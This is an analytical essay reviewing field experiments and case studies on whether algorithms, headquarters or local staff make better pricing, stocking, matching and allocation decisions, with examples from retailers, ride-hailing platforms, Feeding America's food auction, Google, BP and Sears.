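A buyer who orders more should normally run out less often. During the pandemic disruption, the products that people managed had larger orders than those managed by algorithms, but also sold out more often. When every retailer wants more stock, large orders take longer to arrive, and suppliers may not fill them completely. A buyer who ignores this will keep ordering more and waiting longer. One of Alibaba's algorithms learned how suppliers would respond to its orders. In Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps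 Calm*, Linwei Xin, the only academic on the team, gives the example of an order twice the normal size, which might take 30% longer to arrive and have a fill rate 20% lower.

The researchers estimated that, for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the algorithm that modelled suppliers would add $31 million a year to profit and a simpler one would add $19 million. Both gains are useful for a retailer but modest, at less than 1% of sales.

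The algorithms had the clearest advantage with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes. One buyer could be responsible for thousands of products, many of which hardly ever sold, and it is easy to make mistakes in such tedious work. By the end of the contest, algorithms were ordering more than half of Tmall Mart's products, and each buyer had 70% fewer to manage. Buyers still handled the best sellers, the products with frequent promotions, and conversations with suppliers, who may share inside information that the models lack.

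This is roughly the same division of labor as in the car-parts experiments. The algorithm does better with the many products that nobody has time to think about, while people are worth listening to when they have information that the company's database lacks.

### Letting people on the spot set prices

The employees in most of these trials worked at headquarters or managed whole countries. A pharmacy chain in China tested store managers, who are closer to Hayek's "man on the spot". Its headquarters normally set the same prices for every pharmacy, but from September to December 2018 it let the managers of ten stores set their own prices, within limits, for 48 over-the-counter drugs. The managers earned a share of their store's revenue, which gave them a good reason to choose well.

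According to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, the managers did little for two months and then mostly raised the prices of the more expensive drugs. In the last two months these prices were 5.7% higher on average, sales were 7.5% lower, and revenue fell, compared with similar drugs in the same stores whose prices headquarters still set. Managers with few competitors nearby raised prices most. Only inexperienced managers caused a significant loss.

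Iris Wang, one of the researchers, suggests in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that managers can immediately see that a higher price improves the margin, but can't see the customers who will go elsewhere. In laboratory experiments with other participants, people raised prices less when the screen showed demand information without extra clicks. Practice with quick feedback also helped.

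The trial is weaker evidence against local pricing than it seems, because profit can rise while revenue falls. If a drug costs the chain 60 yuan and sells for 100, the chain earns 40 yuan a box. If it charges 5.7% more and sells 7.5% fewer boxes, it earns about 42 yuan for each box it used to sell. On these average figures, gross profit falls only for drugs that cost the chain less than about 30% of the selling price. The managers did badly on the measure that determined their pay, but they may not have reduced the chain's profit.

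By contrast, Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* found better results when salespeople had more authority over discounts. It compared two vehicle dealerships in India over five years. At one, salespeople always needed a manager's approval for a discount. At the other, they could give discounts without approval from the third year. After the change, the second dealership sold about 36 more vehicles a month than the comparison would predict, and its gross profit rose by about 370,000 rupees a month. Its brand's local market share rose by 11 percentage points, and its customers came back for servicing more often.

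But the dealership changed its pay scheme at the same time. Salespeople began to earn a commission on extras such as insurance and accessories, and any discount they gave came out of that commission, so they had a reason to discount only when it would secure a sale. This may be a very good way to delegate pricing, but the study can't separate the effect of the authority from the effect of the commission. With only one dealership on each side, it also can't rule out that something else in one of the two towns affected the results.

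### Copies of salespeople

Some salespeople's knowledge is fairly easy to copy. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American company that cuts and sells aluminum to small industrial firms. The company has no price list, and its 17 salespeople set each price themselves.

The researchers built a statistical model of each salesperson's pricing. They estimated from her past prices how much weight she gave to the cost of the metal, the size of the order, the customer's history and other information on her screen. They did not train the model on which prices had led to a sale, so it could only imitate her. Across all the salespeople, a model of this kind explained 67% of the variation in prices.

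For eight working days, a company randomly divided its salespeople's price quotes into two groups. In one group, after a salesperson entered a price, she received an email showing it beside the price from an algorithm that imitated her own pricing. She could accept, edit or ignore the algorithm's price. In the other group, the email only asked her to check her own price. Profit was 11% higher on the quotes with a recommendation.

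An algorithmic copy of a salesperson can do better than the original because it applies the same rule every time, while a person may price differently after a bad morning. But the 11% profit gain is suspiciously large. Salespeople moved toward the recommendation in only about 19% of cases, so profit on those quotes would have had to rise by more than half to account for the whole gain. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also calculated that letting the copies set every price would raise profit by only 4.9%. Sending the complicated orders to the salespeople and the rest to the copies would raise it by 7.8%.

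Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume in their model that AI can move local knowledge to headquarters. In this company, a simple regression could already do much of this, but a person who had talked to the customer still handled unusual orders better.

The figures of 4.9% and 7.8% are calculated from estimates of how customers would have responded to prices that nobody offered them. In a well-known calculation of the same type, *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* estimates that a car lender's local sales staff raised profit by about 11% by adjusting headquarters' prices, and that a central system using the lender's data could have raised it by up to another 20%. If headquarters' original prices would have earned $100, the local staff earned about $111, and the central system might have earned as much as $133.

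On these figures, local knowledge beats a crude central price list, and a good central algorithm beats both. The pattern is believable, but nobody ran the central system. Estimates of how customers respond to prices are often wrong when they come from past records, because companies tend to change prices for reasons that also affect demand. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, tested this with 389,890 random prices in 82 grocery stores and found that the price changes in typical supermarket data are not enough to recover customers' true responses. The lender's figure of "up to" 20% is a maximum, and it depends on the same kind of estimate, though for loans rather than groceries.

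### Short trials and dependent managers

The trials differ widely in how long they lasted and in who was making decisions:

| Trial | People involved | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Buyers choosing stock for stores across the United States | 12 months |
| Huelden and colleagues | Managers setting one discount for all countries | 15 days and 13 days |
| Caro and Gallien | A pricing committee and country managers | About 3 months |
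| Liu and colleagues | Alibaba's buyers | 16 months |
| *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* | Pharmacy managers | 4 months |
| Gangadhar | Salespeople at one dealership | 3 years after the change |
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Salespeople at a metals company | 8 working days |

The buyers, category managers and committee members each made decisions for many stores or countries at once, so the trials involving them mostly compare central coordination by software with central coordination by staff. Only the pharmacy managers and salespeople dealt directly with customers, and the evidence on them is mixed.

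Each trial also took place inside one company with its own range of products. Buyers did well with new car parts because the warranty system gave their suppliers early information, and there may be nothing similar in groceries. George Mason University's article also notes that the results may not hold in other industries or periods.

None of the managers ran an independent business. The pharmacy managers could change 48 prices within limits set by headquarters, which continued to price everything else. A chain that left pricing to its stores would probably hire, train and pay managers differently. It would also give them more than four months to learn, which matters because the managers in this trial barely changed prices in the first two months and experienced managers did no harm. These trials show what happens when a centrally run company gives up a little control for a short time, but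 they can't show how well a group of independent shops would do.

The trials also treated employees' knowledge as fixed. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager puts effort into learning about her neighborhood only if she expects to gain from it. Zalando's category managers had learned about fashion before the experiment began, and they did not know that the software was ignoring some of their decisions. If a company permanently blocked overrides and its managers knew, they would have less reason to follow fashion. A car-parts buyer whose vetoes never counted might stop asking suppliers what was selling. The algorithm would then beat the managers by a wider margin in later comparisons, partly because they had stopped learning. No trial measured this loss, and thirteen days would have been far too short to see it.

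## Studies of platforms that set prices and matches centrally

Platforms are a harder test of central coordination than stores because the people who supply the assets often own them, so the algorithm has to find prices that the owners will accept. A pharmacy manager who dislikes headquarters' prices can complain or resign, but the firm keeps the pharmacy. Someone who rents out a car through an app can withdraw it for a weekend, cancel a booking or move to a competitor, and the platform cannot order the car back. Owners also know things that the platform has no record of, such as how much they need the car on Saturday.

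### Renting out cars at someone else's price

*The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) reports an experiment at a company through which people rent out their own vehicles, mostly for less than a day. Owners had always set the prices, and about 70% changed their price at most once a month. About 65% of the vehicles were in use for less than 30% of the time their owners offered them. The company takes a percentage of each rental and thought that better prices would reduce the idle time.

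For about two months, the company randomly divided 1,218 owners in one of its largest markets into three groups. Most owners kept setting their own prices. For about 160 owners, an algorithm set all prices to maximize revenue, using data on supply and demand across the platform. Another 160 or so had the same algorithm but could use a slider to raise or lower its prices by up to 30%.

| | Owner sets price | Algorithm sets price | Algorithm sets price, owner has slider |
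|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who left the platform | 8.9% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Time the vehicle was available | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| Bookings cancelled by owners who stayed | 16.5% | 23.4% | 18.0% |
| Revenue of owners who stayed | (baseline) | +53.2% | +51.4% |
| Hours rented | (baseline) | +135% | +100% |
| Revenue per rented hour | (baseline) | −26.2% | −12.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the increase in exits under full central pricing as 30.5%, but it was 30.5 percentage points, meaning owners were more than four times as likely to leave. The paper also reports that cancellations rose by 19.8 points, but this figure counts owners who left as cancelling everything afterwards. Among owners who stayed, cancellations rose by 6.9 points, and with the slider the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

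The revenue figures may overstate the algorithm's benefit because they cover only the owners who stayed, who may be the ones it suited. Including the owners who left changes the result little, with revenue 57% higher under full central pricing. But if an owner leaves in the second month, the trial counts only a few weeks of lost rentals, while the company may lose that car for years.

### Why owners left while earning more

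Filippas and colleagues think the owners and the company wanted different prices. The company earns a share of revenue, so it wants the price that brings in the most revenue, but owners also have to pay for wear on the car, answer renters' questions, and check and clean the car after each rental.

Suppose a car rents for 20 − 2p hours a week at a price of p dollars an hour, and the company keeps 20% of the revenue. At $5 it rents for 10 hours and brings in $50. At $6 it rents for 8 hours and brings in $48.

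| | Price of $5 | Price of $6 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fee | $10.00 | $9.60 |
| Left for an owner whose car costs $0.50 an hour to run | $35.00 | $34.40 |
| Left for an owner whose car costs $2 an hour to run | $20.00 | $22.40 |

The company and the owner of the cheaper car both prefer $5, while the other owner prefers $6. The company can't tell which owner is which. Even if it could, it would still choose $5 unless it expected the owner who prefers $6 to leave, so better data alone would not end the disagreement.

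The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of what the real owners who stayed earned after running costs. Over the two months, owners who set their own prices took in about $840 and their cars covered roughly 690 miles. Those under full central pricing took in about $1,290 over roughly 1,640 miles, and those with a slider about $1,270 over roughly 1,350 miles. At 30 cents a mile, which the paper cites as a median running cost, the three groups had about $630, $790 and $860 left. On these figures, the average owner gained from central pricing and gained more with a slider. But an owner whose car cost more than about 47 cents a mile to run would have done better setting their own prices than under full central pricing, even before counting the time spent on about eight extra rentals.

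Some owners may simply have disliked losing control. In a survey after the trial, 78% of respondents under full central pricing preferred setting their own prices, compared with 48% of those with a slider, though only about 31% of owners replied. When the trial ended, more than half of the owners with a slider were not using it, and nearly all the rest had raised their prices. Filippas and colleagues doubt that the wish for control mattered much, because new and long-standing owners reacted alike. This is weak evidence, since new owners may value control just as much.

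They expect similar conflicts at Airbnb, which also charges a percentage while its hosts deal with cleaning, damage and keys. A pricing tool that hosts could adjust would let the company raise revenue and learn something about those hidden costs. Hosts might still react differently, because their reactions depend heavily on how far an algorithm cuts prices, and the one studied cut them a lot.

### A smaller gain when everyone switched

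The rental company had planned to take over pricing completely, but after the experiment it introduced the slider version across the whole market. Filippas and colleagues compared the following weeks with the same weeks a year earlier. They estimate that the change raised hours rented by 27% to 53% and revenue by 11.8% to 19.5%, depending on how many weeks they counted. These gains are much smaller than those in the experiment, where hours rented rose by 100% and revenue by 51.4%.

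The likely reason is that the cheaper cars in the experiment took some renters from other cars nearby. Once every car had the new prices, only additional rentals counted. Owners' use of the slider explains little of the difference, because over the following year and a half they set prices on average only 3% to 6% above the algorithm's.

Revenue fell after the rollout, but by less than it had the year before. The estimate therefore depends on that one earlier year being a fair comparison, and the lowest revenue figure could be due to chance. The study appeared in Management Science in 2023 as *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, with the same conclusions.

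### Suggesting a price, or letting people bargain

A platform can also leave the pricing decision to sellers and only suggest a price. *How Effective is Suggested Pricing?* describes a field experiment at an e-commerce platform that varied whether sellers saw a suggestion and how high it was. A 30% change in the suggestion moved the listing price by 5% in the same direction. Suggestions had more influence on new sellers and on used items, which are harder to price.

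Lower price suggestions made a sale more likely and raised sellers' revenue. Revenue is an incomplete measure here too, because it leaves out the value of the item the seller gives up. A further experiment indicated that the results would probably hold if the platform made suggestions to everyone, whereas much of the car-rental gain disappeared at that step.

On the ride-hailing app inDriver, riders and drivers negotiate the fare instead of the platform setting it. A rider offers a price, and nearby drivers can accept it, ask for more or ignore it. *Pricing and Efficiency in a Decentralized Ride-Hailing Platform* (Gaineddenova, 2022) examines every request in one city over five months. Riders offered different prices for the same trip under the same conditions, and those who offered more had a better chance of finding a car quickly. Riders in a hurry could therefore pay for speed, even though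 the platform had no way of knowing how urgent their trips were.

Gaineddenova then modelled what would happen if inDriver chose either a high or a low price for each rider. In the model, the platform knows how many drivers are nearby and how far away they are, but not how much the rider values the trip. Welfare is what a trip is worth to people beyond what it costs them. Drivers' welfare was 10% lower than with bargaining under the pricing rule that suited them best, and riders' welfare was 4% lower than with bargaining under the rule that suited riders best.

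Riders who valued their trips highly always lost from central pricing. Those who valued them less could gain, as long as the platform didn't charge the high price too often. When the platform charged it too often, drivers earned more per trip, but not enough to make up for the riders who gave up.

The central system exists only in the model, which gives it just two prices to choose from. Gaineddenova's simplification is reasonable because two prices made up over 93% of offers at most times of day, but a real platform could vary its fares more finely. inDriver, now called inDrive, also supplied the data. According to International Fleet World's *In-app fare bargaining could boost ride-hailing and mobility access*, the consultancy Oxford Economics reached similar conclusions from surveys in seven emerging markets, but it did that work with inDrive, which has an interest in the result.

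A platform may be able to get the benefits of central pricing by changing its fee. *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* models a platform that can't see providers' costs, and whose providers may compete too much or too little if they set their own prices. With an ordinary percentage commission, either central pricing or provider pricing can work better, depending on the market. With a slightly more complicated fee, which combines a fixed part with one that depends on the price or the number of customers, the platform can let providers set prices and do as well as it would by setting them itself. This result is theoretical, and a real platform would still have to work out the right fee.

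### Sending a driver or letting drivers choose

Central matching has a better record than central pricing. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi at first sent each request to every free driver within a set distance and gave the trip to whoever accepted first. Its software now collects requests and free drivers for a few seconds and pairs them all at once. The basic version minimizes total pickup distance. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, by DiDi employees Qin, Tang and colleagues, describes the change and cites *A Taxi Order Dispatch Model based On Combinatorial Optimization*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2017), for the old system.

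Suppose one driver is 1 minute from Anna and 2 minutes from Ben, while another is 3 minutes from Anna and 8 minutes from Ben. If the first driver takes Anna, who is closer, Ben waits 8 minutes, and the pickups take 9 minutes in total. If the software sends the first driver to Ben and the second to Anna, the total is 5 minutes. The first driver has no reason to choose Ben, and probably doesn't know where the other car is.

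The share of requests completed improved by more than 10% in DiDi's own statistics, according to *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which a DiDi employee co-wrote. The paper describes no control group, so other changes may have caused part of the gain. The old system was also a poor version of distributed coordination, because it rewarded drivers for tapping quickly and gave them no way to ask for a better price.

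Later versions of the software also account for where a trip will leave the driver. DiDi uses past trips to estimate how much a driver at each place and time can expect to earn during the rest of the day. If this is 50 yuan where the driver is now, 40 in a suburb and 70 in the city center, a 30-yuan trip to the suburb is worth 30 + 40 − 50 = 20 yuan, and a 20-yuan trip to the center is worth 20 + 70 − 50 = 40. The software therefore ranks the trip to the center higher, despite its lower fare. These location values work like shadow prices.

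Qin and colleagues compared DiDi's old and new matching software by alternating them every three hours, because two randomly chosen groups of drivers would have competed for the same passengers. In several cities, the most advanced version raised drivers' total income and the shares of requests matched and completed by 0.5% to 2%. Both systems were central, and the gain was much smaller than the one DiDi reports from leaving its broadcast system.

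Some drivers who dislike an assigned trip still resist by taking detours to keep the passenger waiting, according to *Dynamic Adjustment of Matching Radii under the Broadcasting Mode* (2023). The paper gives this as one reason to let drivers choose their trips, as some taxi companies' apps and parts of DiDi's service do.

### Uber's full cars and empty taxis

Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared drivers for UberX, Uber's standard service, with taxi drivers in five American cities. UberX drivers had a passenger for about half of their working time. That share was 44% higher than the share for taxi drivers in Boston and 41% higher in San Francisco, but only about 5% higher in New York, where people can easily hail a cab. In Los Angeles, taxis drove 1.46 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, while UberX cars drove 0.56.

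Cramer and Krueger name several likely causes besides better matching. Uber was larger than any single taxi company, its drivers could work when demand was high, and its fares rose at busy times. Taxis often couldn't pick up passengers outside their own area. In many cities the authorities also fixed taxi fares and limited the number of cabs, so this comparison can't show how Uber would perform against taxis that set their own prices.

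The taxi figures for Boston, San Francisco and New York came from 2013, and the Uber figures from 2014 and 2015. Uber's research staff supplied the Uber data, and Krueger disclosed that he had earlier co-written a paper commissioned by the company. The study measured how full the cars were, not who benefited. Cramer and Krueger calculated that UberX drivers could charge 28% less than taxis and earn the same revenue per hour, but riders would save that money only if Uber lowered its fares.

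A newer study of Singapore, *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of matching. It used data from a large taxi operator whose drivers could see requests and decide whether to bid for them. Drivers turned down ordinary trips while they waited for good ones. In a simulation where the software assigned trips automatically, the average driver earned more because the extra trips outweighed the loss of choice. Riders also waited less, so more of them used the app. Drivers could not get this result individually, because a driver who accepts every trip while the others stay picky gets the worst ones. But the simulation measured drivers' gains only in money, and the researchers accept that drivers also lose some autonomy, for which they think platforms should compensate them.

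### Why matching and pricing give different answers

Gaineddenova and the Singapore researchers both used models to study ride-hailing, but distributed decisions did better in her study of pricing and worse in their study of matching. The most likely reason is that the two tasks need different information. Matching cars with riders mostly requires knowing where everyone is, which their phones report automatically. When setting a fare, it would help to know what the trip is worth to the rider and what it costs the driver, but both have good reasons to keep this private. Hayek thought only prices could gather scattered facts of this kind.

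People also disagree more about prices than about matches. Nearly everyone wants a shorter pickup, but an extra dollar on the fare helps the driver at the rider's expense. So a company that sets fares divides money between riders and drivers as well as coordinating them.

Matching does involve some private information, since drivers know when they are tired or which areas feel unsafe. The software can choose which drivers to ask and let them decide. If each driver has a 60% chance of accepting, asking three at once gives a 94% chance that at least one accepts. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) tests asking several drivers at once in simulations. Giving the trip to the first driver who accepted produced the fastest matches, in about 39 seconds on average. Waiting to pick the best of those who accepted produced better matches but took longer.

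Similarly, part of a price depends on things the platform can see, such as demand on a Saturday night, which a central algorithm can respond to much faster than an owner who changes the price once a month. *ride hailing and urban transportation*, a research review, cites an estimate by Castillo (2025) that surge pricing, which raises fares when cars are scarce, makes riders better off by 3.57% of the platform's gross revenue. The slider in the car-rental experiment sensibly divided the work between the algorithm, which followed demand from hour to hour, and owners, who corrected for costs that only they knew.

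### Bigger pools and who controls them

Central matching works better with more cars and riders to choose from. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* models this using data from two large ride-hailing platforms in New York, and finds that the advantage of a big pool doesn't require a single owner. It estimates that the platforms' power over prices wasted 9% of drivers' hours and that splitting riders and drivers between them wasted another 15%. In the model, a merger would make the service more efficient but raise fares. Making it easy for drivers to use both apps at once would also improve efficiency, and it would lower fares and raise the platforms' profits.

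Being able to use another app also gives providers some protection. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) found, using Lyft's data, that drivers did more work for the company after it guaranteed them at least 70% of what riders paid after external fees and showed them how it divided each fare. Their preliminary results suggest that some of the extra hours came from competing apps.

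A platform can also influence decisions that it leaves to others. Independent sellers on Amazon choose their own stock levels, but when several offer the same product, Amazon's software largely determines who gets the next order. Caldentey and Xie (2026), in *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces*, model how a platform could use this. A seller who receives exactly 100 orders every week needs almost no spare stock. If the platform keeps the average at 100 but unpredictably sends 50 in some weeks and 150 in others, the seller has to keep more in reserve, and the platform can charge for storing it. Each seller still gets the same share of orders over time, so the treatment looks even-handed. If the platform makes orders too unpredictable, sellers will stop using its warehouses. Caldentey and Xie do not claim that Amazon does this, and sellers would find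 it hard to tell because they see only their own orders.

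## Organizations that moved decisions to or from the center

When a whole organization changes who makes its decisions, people have much longer to adapt than in a field experiment. But managers tend to reorganize when something is going wrong, and they usually change other things at the same time.

### Bidding for donated food

Feeding America, an American charity, distributes food from manufacturers and retailers to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 its head office decided who got each truckload. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes that system and the auction that replaced it, which he helped design.

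The old system ranked food banks in a queue by how much food each had already received relative to the number of poor people in its area. Feeding America offered each load to the food bank at the head of the queue, which had four to six hours to answer and had to pay for transport if it accepted. Refusing a load counted against a food bank as much as accepting it. As Feeding America intended, a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food.

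But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received, and it knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It also had to approach food banks one at a time, so it could try only a few before the food spoiled or the donor lost patience.

The replacement, called the Choice System, works like this:

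1. Each food bank gets an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. It can spend them only on food in the system.
2. Feeding America lists about 50 truckloads a day. Food banks send in sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. There are two auctions every weekday.
3. At midnight Feeding America hands out the shares spent that day, again according to need. If food banks spent 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total need receives 200.
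4. Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants.
5. A food bank can auction its own surplus food and keep the shares.

Many food bank directors distrusted markets. John Arnold, who sat on the design committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," though he became one of the system's keenest users. The committee therefore protected small food banks by letting them borrow shares without interest and bid jointly for a truckload. It also created a panel to hear complaints, but no food bank had used it by the time Prendergast wrote.

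The food banks' bids set the prices, and the center decides how much each food bank can spend, whereas in Lange's scheme for socialism a central board set the prices and managers chose the quantities. Head office could learn things from the prices that it could not have found in its own records. One pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already had so much produce from local donors.

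Food banks with plenty of food bought less cheap food and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. Those that relied mostly on cheap food got 66% more of it, and 10% more expensive food, than an equal division would have given them. Prendergast (2022) estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million by collecting food from closer by.

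The supply of food also rose. It had been 200–220 million pounds a year before the change, and it grew by over 50 million pounds in the first year and eventually by over 100 million. Food banks' own surplus accounted for only about 12 million pounds a year of the increase. Donors may have given more because the auction quickly found takers for their food. But the study had no comparison group, and in an earlier draft Prendergast (2016) wrote only that supply rose "around the time" of the change.

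Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimated what each food bank needed from its bids between 2014 and 2017, and then simulated other ways of allocating the same donations. He expressed their value as the amount of food that would be worth as much under the Choice System:

| Way of allocating the food | Value in tons a day |
|---|---|
| Each load goes only to the nearest food bank, if it wants it | 64 |
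| Old queue, with about ten offers per load | 215 |
| Queue that continues until somebody accepts | 232 |
| Auctions of one load at a time | 270 |
| Choice System, with many loads auctioned at once | 320 |

Altmann reports this as a welfare gain of 32.7%, but that figure seems to come from dividing the 105-ton gain by the new system's value. Relative to the old system's value, the gain is almost 50%.

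About 16% of the gain from Feeding America's move from central allocation to an auction comes from offering each load to every food bank, which needs no market. Another 36% comes from bids that show how badly a food bank wants a load. The remaining 48% comes from letting food banks see many loads at once before they choose. A head office could also allocate food in batches, but it would still have to learn what each food bank wanted. Prendergast calculates that Feeding America could have designed a better central system with the information it had, but that its results would not have come close to the auction's.

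These estimates depend on models. Altmann had no data on food banks' stocks, so he inferred them from changes in bidding, and he simulated the old queue rather than observing it. Still, the plausible range for the queue is 188 to 251 tons, well below 320. Most of the improvement in who got which food probably came from the switch, though some of it came from the flaws of a slow queue. The extra donations are harder to explain. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the twice-daily auctions were still running 20 years later.

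Giving loads only to the nearest food bank is by far the worst method in the table, because a more distant one will often pay to collect what the nearest doesn't want. The result therefore doesn't favor leaving each food bank to look after itself. The Choice System works because it combines local decisions with a national exchange, and because head office still sets the budgets.

### Auctions for computers and warehouse space

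Google's engineering teams need processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines, and central quotas tend to leave some clusters overcrowded and others underused. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental auction in which teams could buy and sell this capacity with budgets the company gave them.

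In Google's auction, a team lists the bundles of resources it would accept and the most it would pay. Prices start at minimums, which Google sets higher where machines are busier. Wherever demand exceeds supply, the software raises the price and recalculates what each team would buy, until no shortage remains. Suppose a team needs ten machines in either of two clusters and will pay up to $120. At $11 a machine in the crowded cluster and $7 in the quiet one, the team gets machines in the quiet one. If both prices rise above $12, it gets nothing. This resembles a retailer's search for a shadow price, except that the teams state their own values and pay from their budgets.

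Over six auctions, demand raised prices in the crowded clusters. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some teams still paid a large premium to stay where they were, because rebuilding their software to run elsewhere would have cost more. Stokely and colleagues argue that if there had been no auction, the company would have had to decide which teams should move without fully knowing these costs.

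There is little evidence that Google's auction improved on the old allocation. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, and they report no estimate of what the new allocation was worth compared with the old. Google's minimum prices already pushed teams toward less busy clusters, so a central price list that charged more for busy machines might have moved many of the same teams. The auction only looks for prices that remove shortages and doesn't try to find the most valuable allocation. Some teams learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google had to redesign its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

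AI companies now allocate far more computing power, and at least one does so by management decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that senior leaders divide the company's chips between research and products, and research leaders divide the research share among projects. This may suit the work because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once, so an auction would have few bidders, and each team's budget would mostly reflect what the leaders already thought of its project. But without a trial of both methods, nobody can say which would lead to better use of the chips.

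Amazon limits how much warehouse space each independent seller can use, and since 2023 sellers who want more have been able to bid a fee per cubic foot, with the highest bids winning. Sellers can earn back the fee by selling enough goods, so the cost falls mainly on those who fill the extra space with goods that don't sell. Amazon can use the bids to see which sellers value space most, but it still decides how much to offer. It introduced bidding along with other changes to its storage limits, so comparing sellers' results before and after would not isolate the effect of bidding.

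### Carbon trading at BP

Around 2000 the oil company BP let its business units trade greenhouse gas allowances with one another. Headquarters gave each unit a yearly emissions limit, and a unit that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't. In the first trade, according to CFO magazine, a North Sea oil field bought 10,000 tons of allowances at $17 a ton. After the pilot went well, BP extended the scheme to all 127 of its units.

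BP's internal emissions market mainly made managers aware of ways to cut emissions that also saved money, according to *BP's emissions trading system* (Victor and House, 2006), which drew on interviews with managers and traders. The price gave managers little incentive, and no money changed hands when units traded. Headquarters let the market operate only until it cost more than the company was willing to tolerate. Many people credited the market with the fall in BP's emissions from 95 million tonnes in 1998 to 81 million in 2001, figures that come from a company slide in EPA's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016).

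The low volume of trading supports this view. Morgheim (2001) reports that units traded over 1.5 million tons in the first year, about 2% of the company's emissions. Cutting emissions was also only one of the scheme's purposes. Nicholls reports in *Oil firms learn trading lessons* that BP wanted to understand how emissions trading works and to help shape future regulated schemes.

BP's success is therefore better evidence for setting a central target and letting local managers decide how to meet it than for an internal market. Every BP unit with a target could also trade, so the company could not measure the effect of trading separately, but the small volume of trades suggests that trading added little.

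### Betting against the official forecast

A company can also use a market to gather information while its managers still make the decisions. In a corporate prediction market, employees trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract pays one unit when a product launches on time, and it trades at 0.30, the traders collectively put the chance of an on-time launch at about 30%.

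Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, at Ford and at a third company that produces basic materials. They compared each market's forecasts with those of an in-house expert, using the average squared error:

| Company | What employees forecast | Market's error compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | 26% lower |
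| Google | Demand for products, such as the number of Gmail users | 27% lower |
| Third company | Economic figures | 8% to 9% lower |

The Ford comparison is the fairest, because Ford employs specialists to forecast sales and plans its production around their figures. It is also the least certain, since it covers only 13 weeks and a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The experts at the other two companies only helped write the questions, for instance by dividing the possible numbers of Gmail users into equally likely ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred forecasts from those choices, and the experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

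At Ford, the best statistical combination of the two forecasts gave the market's a weight of 0.67 and the expert's a weight of 0.38. So the experts knew something that the traders didn't, and the company would have done better to use both forecasts.

The markets' forecasts also had systematic errors. Google's traders were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, especially projects that they or their friends worked on. Other experienced employees bet against them, and the bias largely disappeared over about two years. Ford's market in new car features did badly because it greatly overrated ideas that got a lukewarm response from employees, but the study covers only that market's first 15 days.

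Better forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. At Google, a senior executive admitted at a company meeting that managers had missed the same hiring goal for six quarters and that the company's prediction market had forecast this. The managers changed their plan and filled the post the next quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known failure. Cowgill had helped set up Google's market, so he had some reason to favor such markets, but these four cases count against their usefulness in practice.

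Google's first prediction market wound down after its founders left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Some employees started another in 2020, which drew more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 people. Its builder is now fairly skeptical. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), he writes that corporate and government trials were all small, and that even accurate public forecasts often go unused. Employees can pool what they know and beat a central forecaster, but a market that only informs managers doesn't transfer any decisions to the employees who trade in it.

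### Sears and Barnes & Noble

Sears gave its units much more independence, with bad results. In 2008 Edward Lampert, who controlled the company and later became its chief executive, divided it into more than 30 units, each with its own president and profit figures. The units had to negotiate with one another, and executives' bonuses depended heavily on how their own unit did. Former executives told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2013 that the appliance unit had to pay another unit to use Kenmore, Sears's own brand, so it promoted competitors' machines, which earned it more. Sears filed for bankruptcy in October 2018.

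An internal market is difficult to run in a department store because the departments affect one another's sales. A shopper who comes in for a washing machine may also buy a coat, but the appliance unit gets no credit for the coat, so it has too little reason to spend money attracting that shopper. Food banks in different regions rarely affect each other this way. Feeding America also wrote rules for the conflicts it could foresee, whereas Lampert's system rewarded units for winning them.

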